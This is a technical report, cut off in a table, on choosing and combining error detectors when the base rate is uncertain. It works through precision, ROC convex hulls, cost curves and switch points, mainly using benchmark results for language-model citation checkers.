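# Choosing error detectors when the rate of errors is uncertain

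## Detectors, base rates and the cost of mistakes

An error detector examines an item and marks it as correct or as an error. The items might be references in a paper, software packages that a coding model recommends, clinical notes or the actions of an AI agent. The detector might be a database lookup, a small statistical model or a second AI system, and engineers usually call it a monitor when it runs on an AI system in use. Practical detectors miss some errors and raise false alarms on some correct items. Which detector is best depends on how often errors occur, and the people choosing one seldom know that rate well.

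The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran a detector of this kind on the 19,525 papers submitted for 2026. Language models sometimes invent references, and many of the papers cited works that do not exist. The detector extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that the detector had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it would flag a reference to a real paper if the citing authors had translated the paper's non-English title. At least three people therefore reviewed each paper with flagged references.

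Next year's organisers, if choosing among several checkers, would want to know what share of references are fabricated, but published estimates are far apart. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers, use a rate of about 2%, with a plausible range of 1–5%. They say published findings pin the rate down "only loosely", partly because auditors have counted affected papers (53 of the 4,841 accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025) and not affected references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no existing work. After rechecking the same papers from their source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Faults in the audit software had produced most of the original figure. Of the 731 "phantom" citations that İlter could match to an entry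 in the papers' bibliographies, none was a fabrication. Part of the gap between 0.14% and 2% may come from different definitions, since HALLMARK counts a real paper cited with the wrong venue as an error and İlter does not.

The rates of other kinds of error are no easier to estimate. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, had five language models write code and found that 2.28% of the packages they named did not exist under one set of prompts and 5.44% under another. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI products that draft clinical notes, 28% to 97% of notes had a verified failure, depending on the standard. An operator also cannot use the share of errors in a test set as an estimate of the error rate in production. More than half of HALLMARK's entries are bad by design, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult benchmarks "are not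 representative of average production traffic".

### One configuration, 10,000 items

Many detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks a threshold and flags every item whose score reaches it. A configuration consists of the detector or detectors, their thresholds and the rule for combining them. The base rate p, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of items in real use that are errors.

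The table shows what one configuration would do with 10,000 references at a base rate of 2%. The detector is Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, which Kim and colleagues asked to judge references without access to any database. The counts follow from the rates they measured.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 181 | 19 | 200 |
| Correct items | 1,509 | 8,291 | 9,800 |
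| Total | 1,690 | 8,310 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of errors that the configuration flags, here 181 of 200, or 90.6%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct items that it flags, 1,509 of 9,800, or 15.4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, 181 of 1,690, or 10.7%. About nine flags in ten are therefore false alarms, even though the detector catches about nine errors in ten.

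TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single row of the table, so neither changes if errors become rarer but stay the same in kind. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it changes with the base rate.

A false positive rate (FPR) measured on one kind of harmless item may not hold for another. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector whose precision, at a 2% attack rate, was 11.7% when all the harmless items were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard cases. The base rate was the same, but the hard cases raised the FPR. The FPR can also change when the data stays the same. Kim and colleagues measured an FPR of 7.2% for Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, on the same test through the same hosted service.

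### What a mistake costs

Let c_FN be the cost of a missed error (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of a configuration, which per item is

$$p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,c_{FN} \;+\; (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,c_{FP}$$

The first term is the cost of misses. A share p of items are errors, the configuration fails to flag a fraction 1 − TPR of them, and each miss costs c_FN. The second term is the cost of false alarms. A share 1 − p of items are correct, the configuration flags a fraction FPR of them, and each false alarm costs c_FP.

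Suppose that a false alarm wastes $2 of a reviewer's time and a fabricated reference in print does $100 of harm. Both figures are invented for illustration. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a false alarm, is then 50. For the configuration in the table, misses cost 0.02 × 0.094 × 100, or about 19 cents per reference, and false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.154 × 2, or about 30 cents, for a total of 49 cents. Flagging nothing would cost $2 per reference and flagging everything $1.96, so on these assumptions the detector is well worth having.

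In practice, it is harder to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake. As Kim and colleagues point out, a flag on a citation is an accusation against a named author, so a false alarm that gets past the human reviewer does much more harm than wasting the reviewer's time.

The formula also omits the cost of running the detector, such as the fee for each call to a language model. It omits the cost of reviewing true alarms too, because Provost and Fawcett set the cost of correct classifications to zero, but a reviewer has to open all 1,690 flagged references to find the 181 bad ones. Leaving out the cost of reviewing true alarms doesn't affect a comparison between two configurations that catch the same number of errors. Otherwise, it slightly favours the one that catches more.

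### How precision falls with the base rate

The precision of a configuration at base rate p is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, scores them with the same formula at a stated base rate. The formula divides the share of items that are true alarms by the share that are alarms of any kind, true or false.

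*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence against deepfake impersonation on voice and video calls. It stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through without intervening. These figures can be treated as a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, because the example assumes one intervention for each attack stopped and none for the other attacks. In practice, a defence could detect an attack but fail to stop it, because the warning came too late or the victim ignored it. The table gives the paper's results for 100,000 interactions, including those for a stronger defence with an FPR of 0.1%.

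| Base rate | FPR | Attacks | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

As attacks become rarer, the same defence goes from roughly one false alarm per attack stopped to eleven, and then to more than a hundred. The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are fewer attacks to catch. If the base rate falls tenfold, the defence needs a false positive rate ten times lower to regain its old precision.

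If the base rate of errors is p, the odds of an error are p/(1 − p), and the odds that a flagged item is an error are those odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. For the weaker defence, TPR/FPR is 90. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alarm is genuine are 90 to 99, a little under even. At 0.1%, the odds that an alarm is genuine are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. When errors are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct flags, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate.

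Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, since operators rarely know the true one. They also note that low precision can be acceptable. For example, many more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Precision doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. At a given base rate, it depends only on the ratio TPR/FPR, so a detector can rank highly while missing many errors. In HALLMARK, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro catches 47.6% of bad references with an FPR of 5.0%, a ratio of 9.5 against 5.9 for Opus 4.7. It therefore has higher precision than Opus 4.7 at every base rate, even though it misses more than half the errors.

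### ROC space

TPR and FPR don't depend on the base rate, so they can serve as coordinates. ROC space (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) has FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and each configuration is one point in it. As Provost and Fawcett explain, the lower left corner (0, 0) represents never flagging, the upper right corner (1, 1) represents flagging everything, and the upper left corner (0, 1) represents perfect detection. Random guessing falls on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

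A detector that produces scores has a curve in this plane, with each threshold giving one point. When the threshold is too high for any item to reach, the point is (0, 0). Lowering the threshold flags more items, so neither TPR nor FPR can fall, and the point moves up and to the right until everything is flagged at (1, 1). The rates at a chosen threshold may differ from those the operator intended. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks caught 68.2% of those in the test set.

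A detector whose point lies above and to the left of another's is better whatever the base rate and the costs. In HALLMARK, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at (0.161, 0.916), beats DeepSeek-V3.2, at (0.702, 0.911), on both coordinates. Opus 4.7 is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini is further left, so choosing between them requires the base rate and the costs, which the plane doesn't show.

People often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, and it also doesn't depend on the base rate. In the deepfake example, the AUC would be the same at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that a detector with a respectable-sounding AUC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate.

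### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all items that a configuration labels correctly, is an even worse guide. In the table of 10,000 references, Opus 4.7 labels 181 + 8,291 correctly, an accuracy of 84.7%. A rule that flags nothing scores 98%. Provost and Fawcett give a more extreme example, where correct items outnumber errors by 999 to 1 and a rule that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

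When both costs in the cost formula are 1, it gives the share of items labelled wrongly, which is one minus the accuracy. Ranking detectors by accuracy therefore assumes that a missed error costs as much as a false alarm. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and add that accuracy also requires a stable base rate. They surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them.

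"Balanced accuracy" is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct items passed. A rule that flags nothing does not score highly on it, but the measure weights the two shares equally whatever the base rate. Opus 4.7 has a balanced accuracy of 87.6%, yet at a base rate of 2%, nine in ten of its flags are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, warns that balanced accuracy may overstate clinical usefulness because of this equal weighting.

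Expected cost avoids these problems, but it needs a value for p. With the same invented costs of $2 and $100, the ranking of the two models that ROC space could not separate depends on that value. At a base rate of 2%, Opus 4.7 costs 49 cents per reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $1.15 and flagging nothing costs $2. At İlter's 0.14%, the order reverses, and flagging nothing costs 14 cents, Gemini 17 cents and Opus 32 cents. An operator who knows only that the rate lies in that range needs to know where the best choice changes, how to test a choice when both the base rate and the costs are uncertain, and how much of the answer carries over to a system other than the one used to measure the detectors.

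## Why the cheapest detector changes as errors become more common

When a missed error costs $100 and a false alarm costs $2, the cheapest detector changes at a base rate somewhere between 0.14% and 2%. The easiest way to find where it changes is to combine the base rate and the two costs into one number.

### Combining the base rate and the costs

Dividing the expected cost per item by (1 − p)c_FP gives

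$$k\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + \mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}}$$

The divisor is the same for every configuration, so dividing by it doesn't change which one is cheapest. The expression now contains only the detector's own two rates and k, the odds-cost product, which is the odds of an error multiplied by the cost ratio. At a base rate of 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, so a cost ratio of 50 gives a k of 1.02. At 0.14%, the same cost ratio gives a k of 0.07.

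On this scale, flagging nothing costs k and flagging everything costs 1. When k is 1.02, missing every error costs slightly more than raising a false alarm on every correct item.

The base rate and the cost ratio affect the ranking of detectors only through k, so a base rate of 2% with a cost ratio of 50 gives the same ranking as a base rate of 9.3% with a cost ratio of 10. But uncertainty about the base rate also multiplies uncertainty about the costs. If the base rate is between 1% and 5% and the cost ratio is between 10 and 100, k could be anywhere from 0.10 to 5.3, a fiftyfold range.

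Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used expected cost in the same way to work out how best to operate software that watches for intruders on computer systems. Several papers rescale k to run from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to plot. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, use k/(1 + k) and call it "probability cost". Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, use the same formula and call it "skew". Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, use 1/(1 + k), which reverses the scale.

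### Where two configurations cost the same

Suppose that configuration B catches more errors than configuration A but also raises more false alarms. They cost the same when

$$k\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_A) + \mathrm{FPR}_A = k\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_B) + \mathrm{FPR}_B$$

Solving for k gives the value at which the cheaper choice changes:

$$k^* = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_A}{\mathrm{TPR}_B-\mathrm{TPR}_A}$$

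The base rate at which this happens, the switch point, depends on the cost ratio:

$$p^* = \frac{k^*}{k^* + \text{cost ratio}}$$

Below the switch point A is cheaper, and above it B is cheaper.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro (TPR 0.476, FPR 0.050) and Opus 4.7 (TPR 0.906, FPR 0.154), k* is 0.104/0.430, or 0.242. The switch point, above which Opus 4.7 is cheaper, is an error rate of 0.48% at a cost ratio of 50 and 2.4% at a cost ratio of 10.

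A more sensitive model can become the better choice as errors become more common, because it has more errors to find and slightly fewer correct items to flag by mistake. Among 10,000 references at a base rate of 2%, Opus, the more sensitive model, catches 86 more bad ones than Gemini but raises 1,019 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra catch. At that rate, Opus is the better choice only if a missed error is worse than about 12 false alarms. At a base rate of 5%, Opus catches 215 more bad references and raises 988 more false alarms, or fewer than five for each extra catch.

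Some pairs have no switch point. If B catches more errors than A without raising more false alarms, B dominates A. In that case k* is zero or negative, so B is cheaper whenever there are any errors to catch.

### Flagging nothing and flagging everything

An operator can also skip the detector and either flag nothing or flag every item for review. These options are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) in ROC space, so the switch-point formula applies to them too. A configuration is cheaper than flagging nothing when k is above FPR/TPR, and cheaper than flagging everything when k is below (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR). Drummond and Holte call the conditions between these limits the classifier's "operating range". For Opus, this range is k between 0.17 and 9.0, or a base rate between 1.7% and 47% at a cost ratio of 10.

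The lower limit is also a limit on precision. Every true flag saves the cost of a miss, and every false flag adds the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, a detector costs less than flagging nothing only when more than one flag in eleven is right. In general, precision has to be above 1/(1 + cost ratio).

Medical researchers make the same two comparisons when they judge whether a disease prediction model is worth using. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, decision curve analysis, which plots the "net benefit" of each model. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the false positives weighted by how much harm they do. The graph also has lines for treating nobody and treating everybody, and a model is useful only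 where it lies above both. Net benefit equals the base rate minus the ratio of expected cost to c_FN, so the model with the highest net benefit is always the one with the lowest expected cost.

These two baselines are easy to forget. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of learning methods, which had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At ratios of 5 and 10, a rule that put every item in the same class would have had a lower cost than any of the decision trees they trained. In *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, Holte and Drummond cite a similar finding that programs for predicting which parts of software contain faults in many cases barely beat the trivial rules, especially where the risk was very high or very low.

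### A worked example with citation checkers

HALLMARK's main collection has 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are genuine records from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The HALLMARK researchers made bad references by corrupting genuine records, having language models invent some, and writing others to get past particular checkers. They also collected 108 fabricated references from published papers.

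The bad references fall into 14 types. A checker can spot some with a single lookup, for example when the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) doesn't exist. Others are much subtler, such as a reference that changes the title of a famous paper from "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want".

The rates here come from part of the benchmark with 513 genuine references and 606 bad ones. Gemini and the two Claude models judged these from memory. The HALLMARK researchers also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, allowing it up to five database lookups per reference. The lookups raised its TPR from 0.837 to 0.967, but also its FPR from 0.411 to 0.478. The model tends to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it, and many real papers are missing from at least one database.

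HALLMARK does not calculate switch points. Those below were calculated for this report from the paper's published rates. They account for mistakes but not for the cost of running each model.

| Cheapest choice | TPR | FPR | k | Base rate if cost ratio is 10 | Base rate if cost ratio is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | below 0.105 | below 1.0% | below 0.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.105–0.242 | 1.0–2.4% | 0.21–0.48% |
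| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.242–0.70 | 2.4–6.5% | 0.48–1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.70–6.2 | 6.5–38% | 1.4–11% |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 | 6.2–15.8 | 38–61% | 11–24% |
| Flag everything | 1 | 1 | above 15.8 | above 61% | above 24% |

The best option changes within the plausible range for the rate of fabricated references, 1% to 5%. At a cost ratio of 10, using no detector is marginally best at 1%, Gemini is best at 2% and Opus is best at 5%. At a cost ratio of 50, Opus is best at 1% and Sonnet is best at both 2% and 5%.

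The next table shows how the choice of detector affects the expected cost of mistakes per 10,000 references at a cost ratio of 10. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Base rate | No detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 with lookups | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 760 | 1,579 | 1,644 | 4,773 | 9,950 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,538 | 1,697 | 1,746 | 4,750 | 9,800 |
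| 5% | 5,000 | 3,095 | 1,933 | 1,950 | 4,706 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,880 | 3,112 | 2,968 | 4,484 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 26,450 | 5,470 | 5,005 | 4,040 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 70,000 | 36,830 | 7,042 | 6,363 | 3,744 | 3,000 |

At a base rate of 2%, the costs of Gemini, Opus and Sonnet are within 14% of each other, so picking the wrong one loses an operator little. At 20%, an operator using Gemini would pay more than three times as much as one using Sonnet. A base rate that high is unlikely in published papers but could occur in a queue of references that somebody already suspects.

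### How firm these switch points are

A switch point is a ratio of two differences, so when the differences are small, a few references can move it a long way. For example, Sonnet caught about six more of the 606 bad references than Opus did, and wrongly flagged about four more of the 513 genuine ones. If Sonnet had caught three fewer bad references, the switch point between the two models would be about 12% instead of 6.5%. But the models are so close that the choice between them is unimportant. Even at an error rate of 20%, Opus costs only 5% more than Sonnet.

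The upper end of the table is also sensitive to small changes in TPR. HALLMARK reports TPRs between 0.97 and 0.99 for language models with database lookups. If GPT-5.1's TPR were 0.99 instead of 0.967, flagging everything would become the cheapest choice at an error rate of 84%, not 61%. The shift is large because the share of errors missed would fall from 3.3% to 1%, a drop of more than two thirds.

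A bigger problem is that Gemini's rates are from May 2026, while those for Opus and Sonnet are from September. In May, Opus had a TPR of 0.752 and an FPR of 0.072, and Sonnet had a TPR of 0.781 and an FPR of 0.127. With the May rates for all three models and a cost ratio of 10, neither Gemini nor Sonnet is ever the cheapest choice, though Sonnet comes close. Using no detector is cheapest at base rates up to 0.9%, then Opus up to 16%, then GPT-5.1 with lookups up to 61%. At a base rate of 2%, an operator using the most recent figures for each model would choose Gemini, but one using the May figures for all three would choose Opus. The change in the hosted models affects the choice more here than moderate uncertainty about the base rate does.

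### Which configurations can ever be best

The six choices in the table form 15 pairs, but only five of the switch points between them matter. For example, Gemini and Sonnet cost the same when k is 0.252, but Opus is cheaper than both there. An operator comparing many detectors and thresholds needs a way to find the switch points that matter.

Provost and Fawcett do this with lines in ROC space. All points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, which they call an iso-performance line. Its slope is

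$$\frac{c_{FP}\,(1-p)}{c_{FN}\,p} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Lines further towards the upper left have a lower cost, so the cheapest configuration is the first point that a line with slope 1/k touches as it slides from beyond the upper left corner towards the lower right. When errors are rare, k is small and the line is steep, so it first touches a point near the left edge, where there are few false alarms. As errors become more common, the line gets flatter and first touches points that are higher and further right.

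In Provost and Fawcett's example, correct items outnumber errors by five to one. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, k is 0.2 and the line has a slope of 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much, k is 5 and the slope is 1/5, so the line touches a different classifier.

The points that such a line can touch first are the corners of the convex hull. The relevant part of the hull is shaped like a string stretched tightly from (0, 0) to (1, 1) over the top of all the other points. Provost and Fawcett prove that, whatever the base rate and costs, at least one of these corners has the lowest expected cost. They argue that a line through any point below the string must also cross the string, on a straight stretch between two corners. Unless the line runs along that stretch, one of those two corners lies on a better line.

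The straight stretches between corners correspond to switch points, since each has a slope of 1/k* for the two configurations at its ends. This gives a simple procedure that needs no graph:

1. Start with flagging nothing, and calculate k* between it and every other configuration.
2. The configuration with the smallest k* is the next corner, and that k* is where it takes over.
3. Repeat from the new corner, considering only configurations with a higher TPR, until flagging everything comes next.

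In the citation example, the values of k* starting from flagging nothing are 0.105 for Gemini, 0.170 for Opus, 0.176 for Sonnet, 0.494 for GPT-5.1 with lookups, and 1 for flagging everything. Gemini comes first because its value is the smallest. Starting from Gemini, the smallest value is 0.242 for Opus, so Opus comes next.

A configuration can lie below the hull even if no other configuration dominates it. The simplest checker that HALLMARK tests only looks up each reference's DOI. It has a TPR of 0.218 and an FPR of 0.043, the lowest FPR of any checker developed independently of the benchmark, so none of those checkers dominates it. But it is cheaper than Gemini only when k is below 0.027, and cheaper than flagging nothing only when k is above 0.197. No value of k satisfies both conditions, so the DOI checker is never the cheapest choice, at least if one ignores running costs.

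The DOI checker also does worse than running Gemini on a random 86% of references and leaving the rest unchecked. That would give the same FPR, 0.043, but a TPR of 0.41, nearly twice the DOI checker's. Provost and Fawcett show that an operator can reach any point on the hull by randomly mixing the two configurations at the ends of the segment containing that point. A mixture is never cheaper than both of its configurations, but it can help an operator who has to keep the FPR below a fixed limit.

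For a detector that gives scores, every threshold is a separate configuration, and many can be unnecessary. In a small example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, with 15 items and 12 possible thresholds, the hull has only six corners, including flagging nothing and flagging everything, so half the thresholds are unnecessary. Sometimes a detector's whole curve lies below the hull, and the operator can discard the detector. Adding a new configuration can also push old ones off the hull. The new configuration can be a combination of two detectors that flags an item when both do, or when either does.

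One detector becomes better than the other at the value of k for which a single iso-performance line touches both ROC curves. The curves often cross, but Drummond and Holte point out that the crossing has little to do with where this switch happens. At a given k, the operator would use each detector at its best threshold, and these thresholds are usually at different places on the two curves.

An operator who doesn't yet know the base rate or the costs of mistakes can keep every configuration on the hull and choose one when they become clear. Provost and Fawcett recommend building a hybrid system that does this. The operator can discard every configuration below the hull, because no base rate or costs of mistakes would make it the cheapest choice.

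### Cost curves

Slopes are hard to judge by eye, and ROC space doesn't directly show how much more one configuration costs than another, so Drummond and Holte draw a different graph. The horizontal axis is k/(1 + k), which equals the base rate if both kinds of mistake cost the same. The vertical axis is expected cost, as a fraction of the cost of getting every item wrong.

Each configuration is a straight line on this graph. Its height is FPR at the left edge, where only false alarms matter, and 1 − TPR at the right edge, where only misses matter. The line for flagging nothing rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. Gemini's line rises from 0.050 to 0.524, while Opus's falls from 0.154 to 0.094. They cross at 0.195 on the horizontal axis, which corresponds to the k* of 0.242 calculated above.

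The lowest line at any position is the cheapest configuration there. Drummond and Holte call the lowest stretches, taken together, the "lower envelope". Each line in it corresponds to a corner of the convex hull, and each bend is a switch point. The vertical gap between two lines is the extra cost of choosing the worse configuration.

In one example, Drummond and Holte used data on Japanese credit applications to compare C4.5, which learns a decision tree, with 1R, which learns a rule based on a single feature. The lines cross at 0.445, with the tree better below that value and the rule better above it. Because 44.5% of the applications in the dataset were positive, comparing accuracy at that base rate would have shown the two to be about equal, without revealing that each is better under different conditions.

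An operator often needs only a rough estimate to use such a graph. Holte and Drummond describe a study of models that predict which land is at risk of landslides. The base rate and costs vary from place to place and are hard to estimate, but one model was best wherever the value on the horizontal axis was below 0.8, and another was best above it. A planner only had to decide which side of 0.8 a locality was on.

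The lower envelope can be too optimistic for detectors that output scores, because it assumes that the operator will find the best threshold for every combination of base rate and costs. Millard and colleagues note that this may not be possible in practice. They discuss an alternative policy, which treats the score as the probability of an error and flags an item when that probability is at least 1/(1 + cost ratio). If a miss costs as much as nine false alarms, for example, the threshold is 10%. Plotting the cost of this policy gives a "Brier curve". The curve's height above the lower envelope shows how much the operator could save by correcting the scores.

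This policy works well only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the items with a score of 10% are errors. HALLMARK reports an average calibration error for citation checkers of about 5 percentage points with Opus and about 30 with Gemini, so an operator who wanted Gemini to catch more errors could not just calculate a lower threshold and trust the result. Even well-calibrated scores need adjusting for a new base rate. More than half the references in this portion of HALLMARK are bad, so probabilities that are right there would be far too high for a conference where 2% are bad.

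### When one configuration dominates the others

In the citation example, a fifth configuration removes nearly all the switch points. HALLMARK combines its own rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, with Sonnet 4.6 in a cascade. The checker runs on every reference and passes the ones it can't classify to Sonnet, which can look them up in databases. If neither confirms a reference, the cascade flags it. This cascade has a TPR of 0.990 and an FPR of 0.037, so it dominates Gemini, Opus, Sonnet on its own and GPT-5.1 with lookups.

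At a cost ratio of 10, the cascade is the cheapest choice when the base rate is between 0.37% and 91%. Below that range, flagging nothing is cheaper, and above it, flagging everything is cheaper. An operator who has the cascade no longer needs to know whether the base rate is 1% or 5%. With the earlier costs of $100 and $2, the cascade would be worth using even at İlter's base rate of 0.14%, where it costs about 7.5 cents per reference, compared with 14 cents for flagging nothing.

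The researchers warn that these figures are an upper bound on performance, because they developed the rule-based checker alongside the benchmark and it may do worse on other references. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the cascade's TPR stayed at 0.990, its FPR would have to rise from 0.037 to about 0.104 before any of the other four detectors became the cheapest choice at any base rate. Gemini would be the first to do so. On a second portion of the benchmark, the cascade's FPR was 0.058.

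An operator can sometimes rule out a detector even when no other detector dominates it. If the cascade's FPR were 0.058, it would no longer dominate Gemini, whose FPR is 0.050. Gemini would still never be the cheapest choice, because the cascade catches more than twice as many errors. If k were low enough for Gemini's slightly lower FPR to outweigh the extra errors the cascade catches, flagging nothing would be cheaper than using either.

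### Does a ranking carry over to other base rates?

HALLMARK states that the relative order of tools on a benchmark "transfers unchanged to any deployment prevalence". As evidence, it reports the precision of four models at seven base rates from 0.5% to 30%. Opus's precision rises from 2.9% to 71.6%, but the models rank in the same order at every base rate: Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5.1 without lookups, then DeepSeek-V3.2.

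As long as each detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same, the detector with the highest TPR/FPR has the highest precision at every base rate of errors.

The order of detectors by expected cost changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5%, the four models in the table of costs above are, from cheapest to most expensive, Gemini, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 with lookups, which is also their order by precision. At 50%, the order by cost is reversed, while the order by precision stays the same. Ranking detectors by the cost of their mistakes amounts to ranking them by FPR when errors are extremely rare, because there is almost nothing to miss, and by TPR when nearly every item is an error.

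A detector starts to beat flagging nothing when k reaches FPR/TPR, so the detector with the highest precision becomes worthwhile at the lowest base rate. That is why Gemini comes first in the citation example. But precision doesn't determine when an operator should replace Gemini with a more sensitive detector.

HALLMARK recognises this elsewhere. Its deployment advice says that the choice depends on the base rate, the cost ratio and how much time reviewers have, and it recommends more sensitive tools where a miss is very costly. One of the tools it suggests for that situation, DeepSeek-V3.2, is hard to defend. Sonnet dominates it, so whatever the costs of mistakes, DeepSeek-V3.2 could be the better choice only if it were cheaper to run.

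Their main conclusion, that the false positive rate (FPR) decides whether a checker is usable, also depends on the cost ratio. At a base rate of 2%, Gemini, the low-FPR model, is cheapest only if a miss costs between about 5 and 12 times as much as a false alarm. Opus is cheapest at ratios from about 12 to 34, and Sonnet from about 34 to 305. The researchers say that a missed fabrication is usually the worse error. If it is more than about 12 times worse, a model with about three times Gemini's FPR is a better choice by their own figures.

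An operator may still have good reason to require a minimum precision, since reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical-care doctors in South Korea about systems that warn of a patient's decline. The median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be genuine.

In ROC space, a minimum precision corresponds to a straight line through (0, 0), and only configurations on or above it are acceptable. The line is steeper when errors are rarer. To reach 28.5% precision, the TPR must be at least 7.6 times the FPR at a base rate of 5%, and at least 19.5 times at 2%.

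If citation reviewers had the same requirement, the choice of checker would change. At a base rate of 5% and a cost ratio of 10, Opus is the cheapest of the four models, but only 23.6% of its flags are correct. Gemini meets the requirement, with 33.4% of its flags correct, although its mistakes cost 60% more. At a base rate of 2%, none of the four models is precise enough, but the cascade still is, at about 35%.

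## Combining two detectors: when both must agree and when one alarm is enough

An operator with two detectors can run both on every item instead of choosing between them. The AND rule flags an item only if both detectors flag it, and the OR rule flags an item if either does. Compared with either detector alone, AND raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors, and OR does the opposite. AND is therefore generally better when errors are rare, and OR when they are common, but how much either rule helps depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes.

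Combining two detectors can give better results than any point on the convex hull of the separate detectors, because two verdicts on the same item carry more information than one. Choosing one configuration, or mixing two at random, uses only one verdict for each item. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) gives a method for making the best use of both verdicts.

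### Sorting the four outcomes

When detectors A and B examine an item, there are four possible outcomes: both flag it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. A rule for combining the detectors specifies which outcomes count as a flag, so there are 16 possible rules. At most five are worth considering, including flagging nothing and flagging everything.

To find the best rules, Barreno and colleagues calculate each outcome's likelihood ratio, which is the share of errors that produce the outcome divided by the share of correct items that produce it. They sort the outcomes by this ratio and flag those with the highest ratios first. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule with the same false positive rate catches more errors.

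Their paper sets a limit on false positives and asks how many errors a rule can catch within it. An operator who knows k, the odds-cost product, can find the cut-off directly. Just as a single detector is cheaper than flagging nothing only when its TPR/FPR is above 1/k, an outcome is worth flagging only when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose A has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and B is more cautious, with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.02. Suppose also that they are independent, so B is no more likely to miss an error that A has missed, and no more likely to flag a correct item that A has flagged. We can then find the share of each outcome by multiplying. For example, both detectors flag 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of errors and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of correct items.

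| Outcome | Share of errors | Share of correct items | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an error if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 63% | 0.1% | 630 | 86% |
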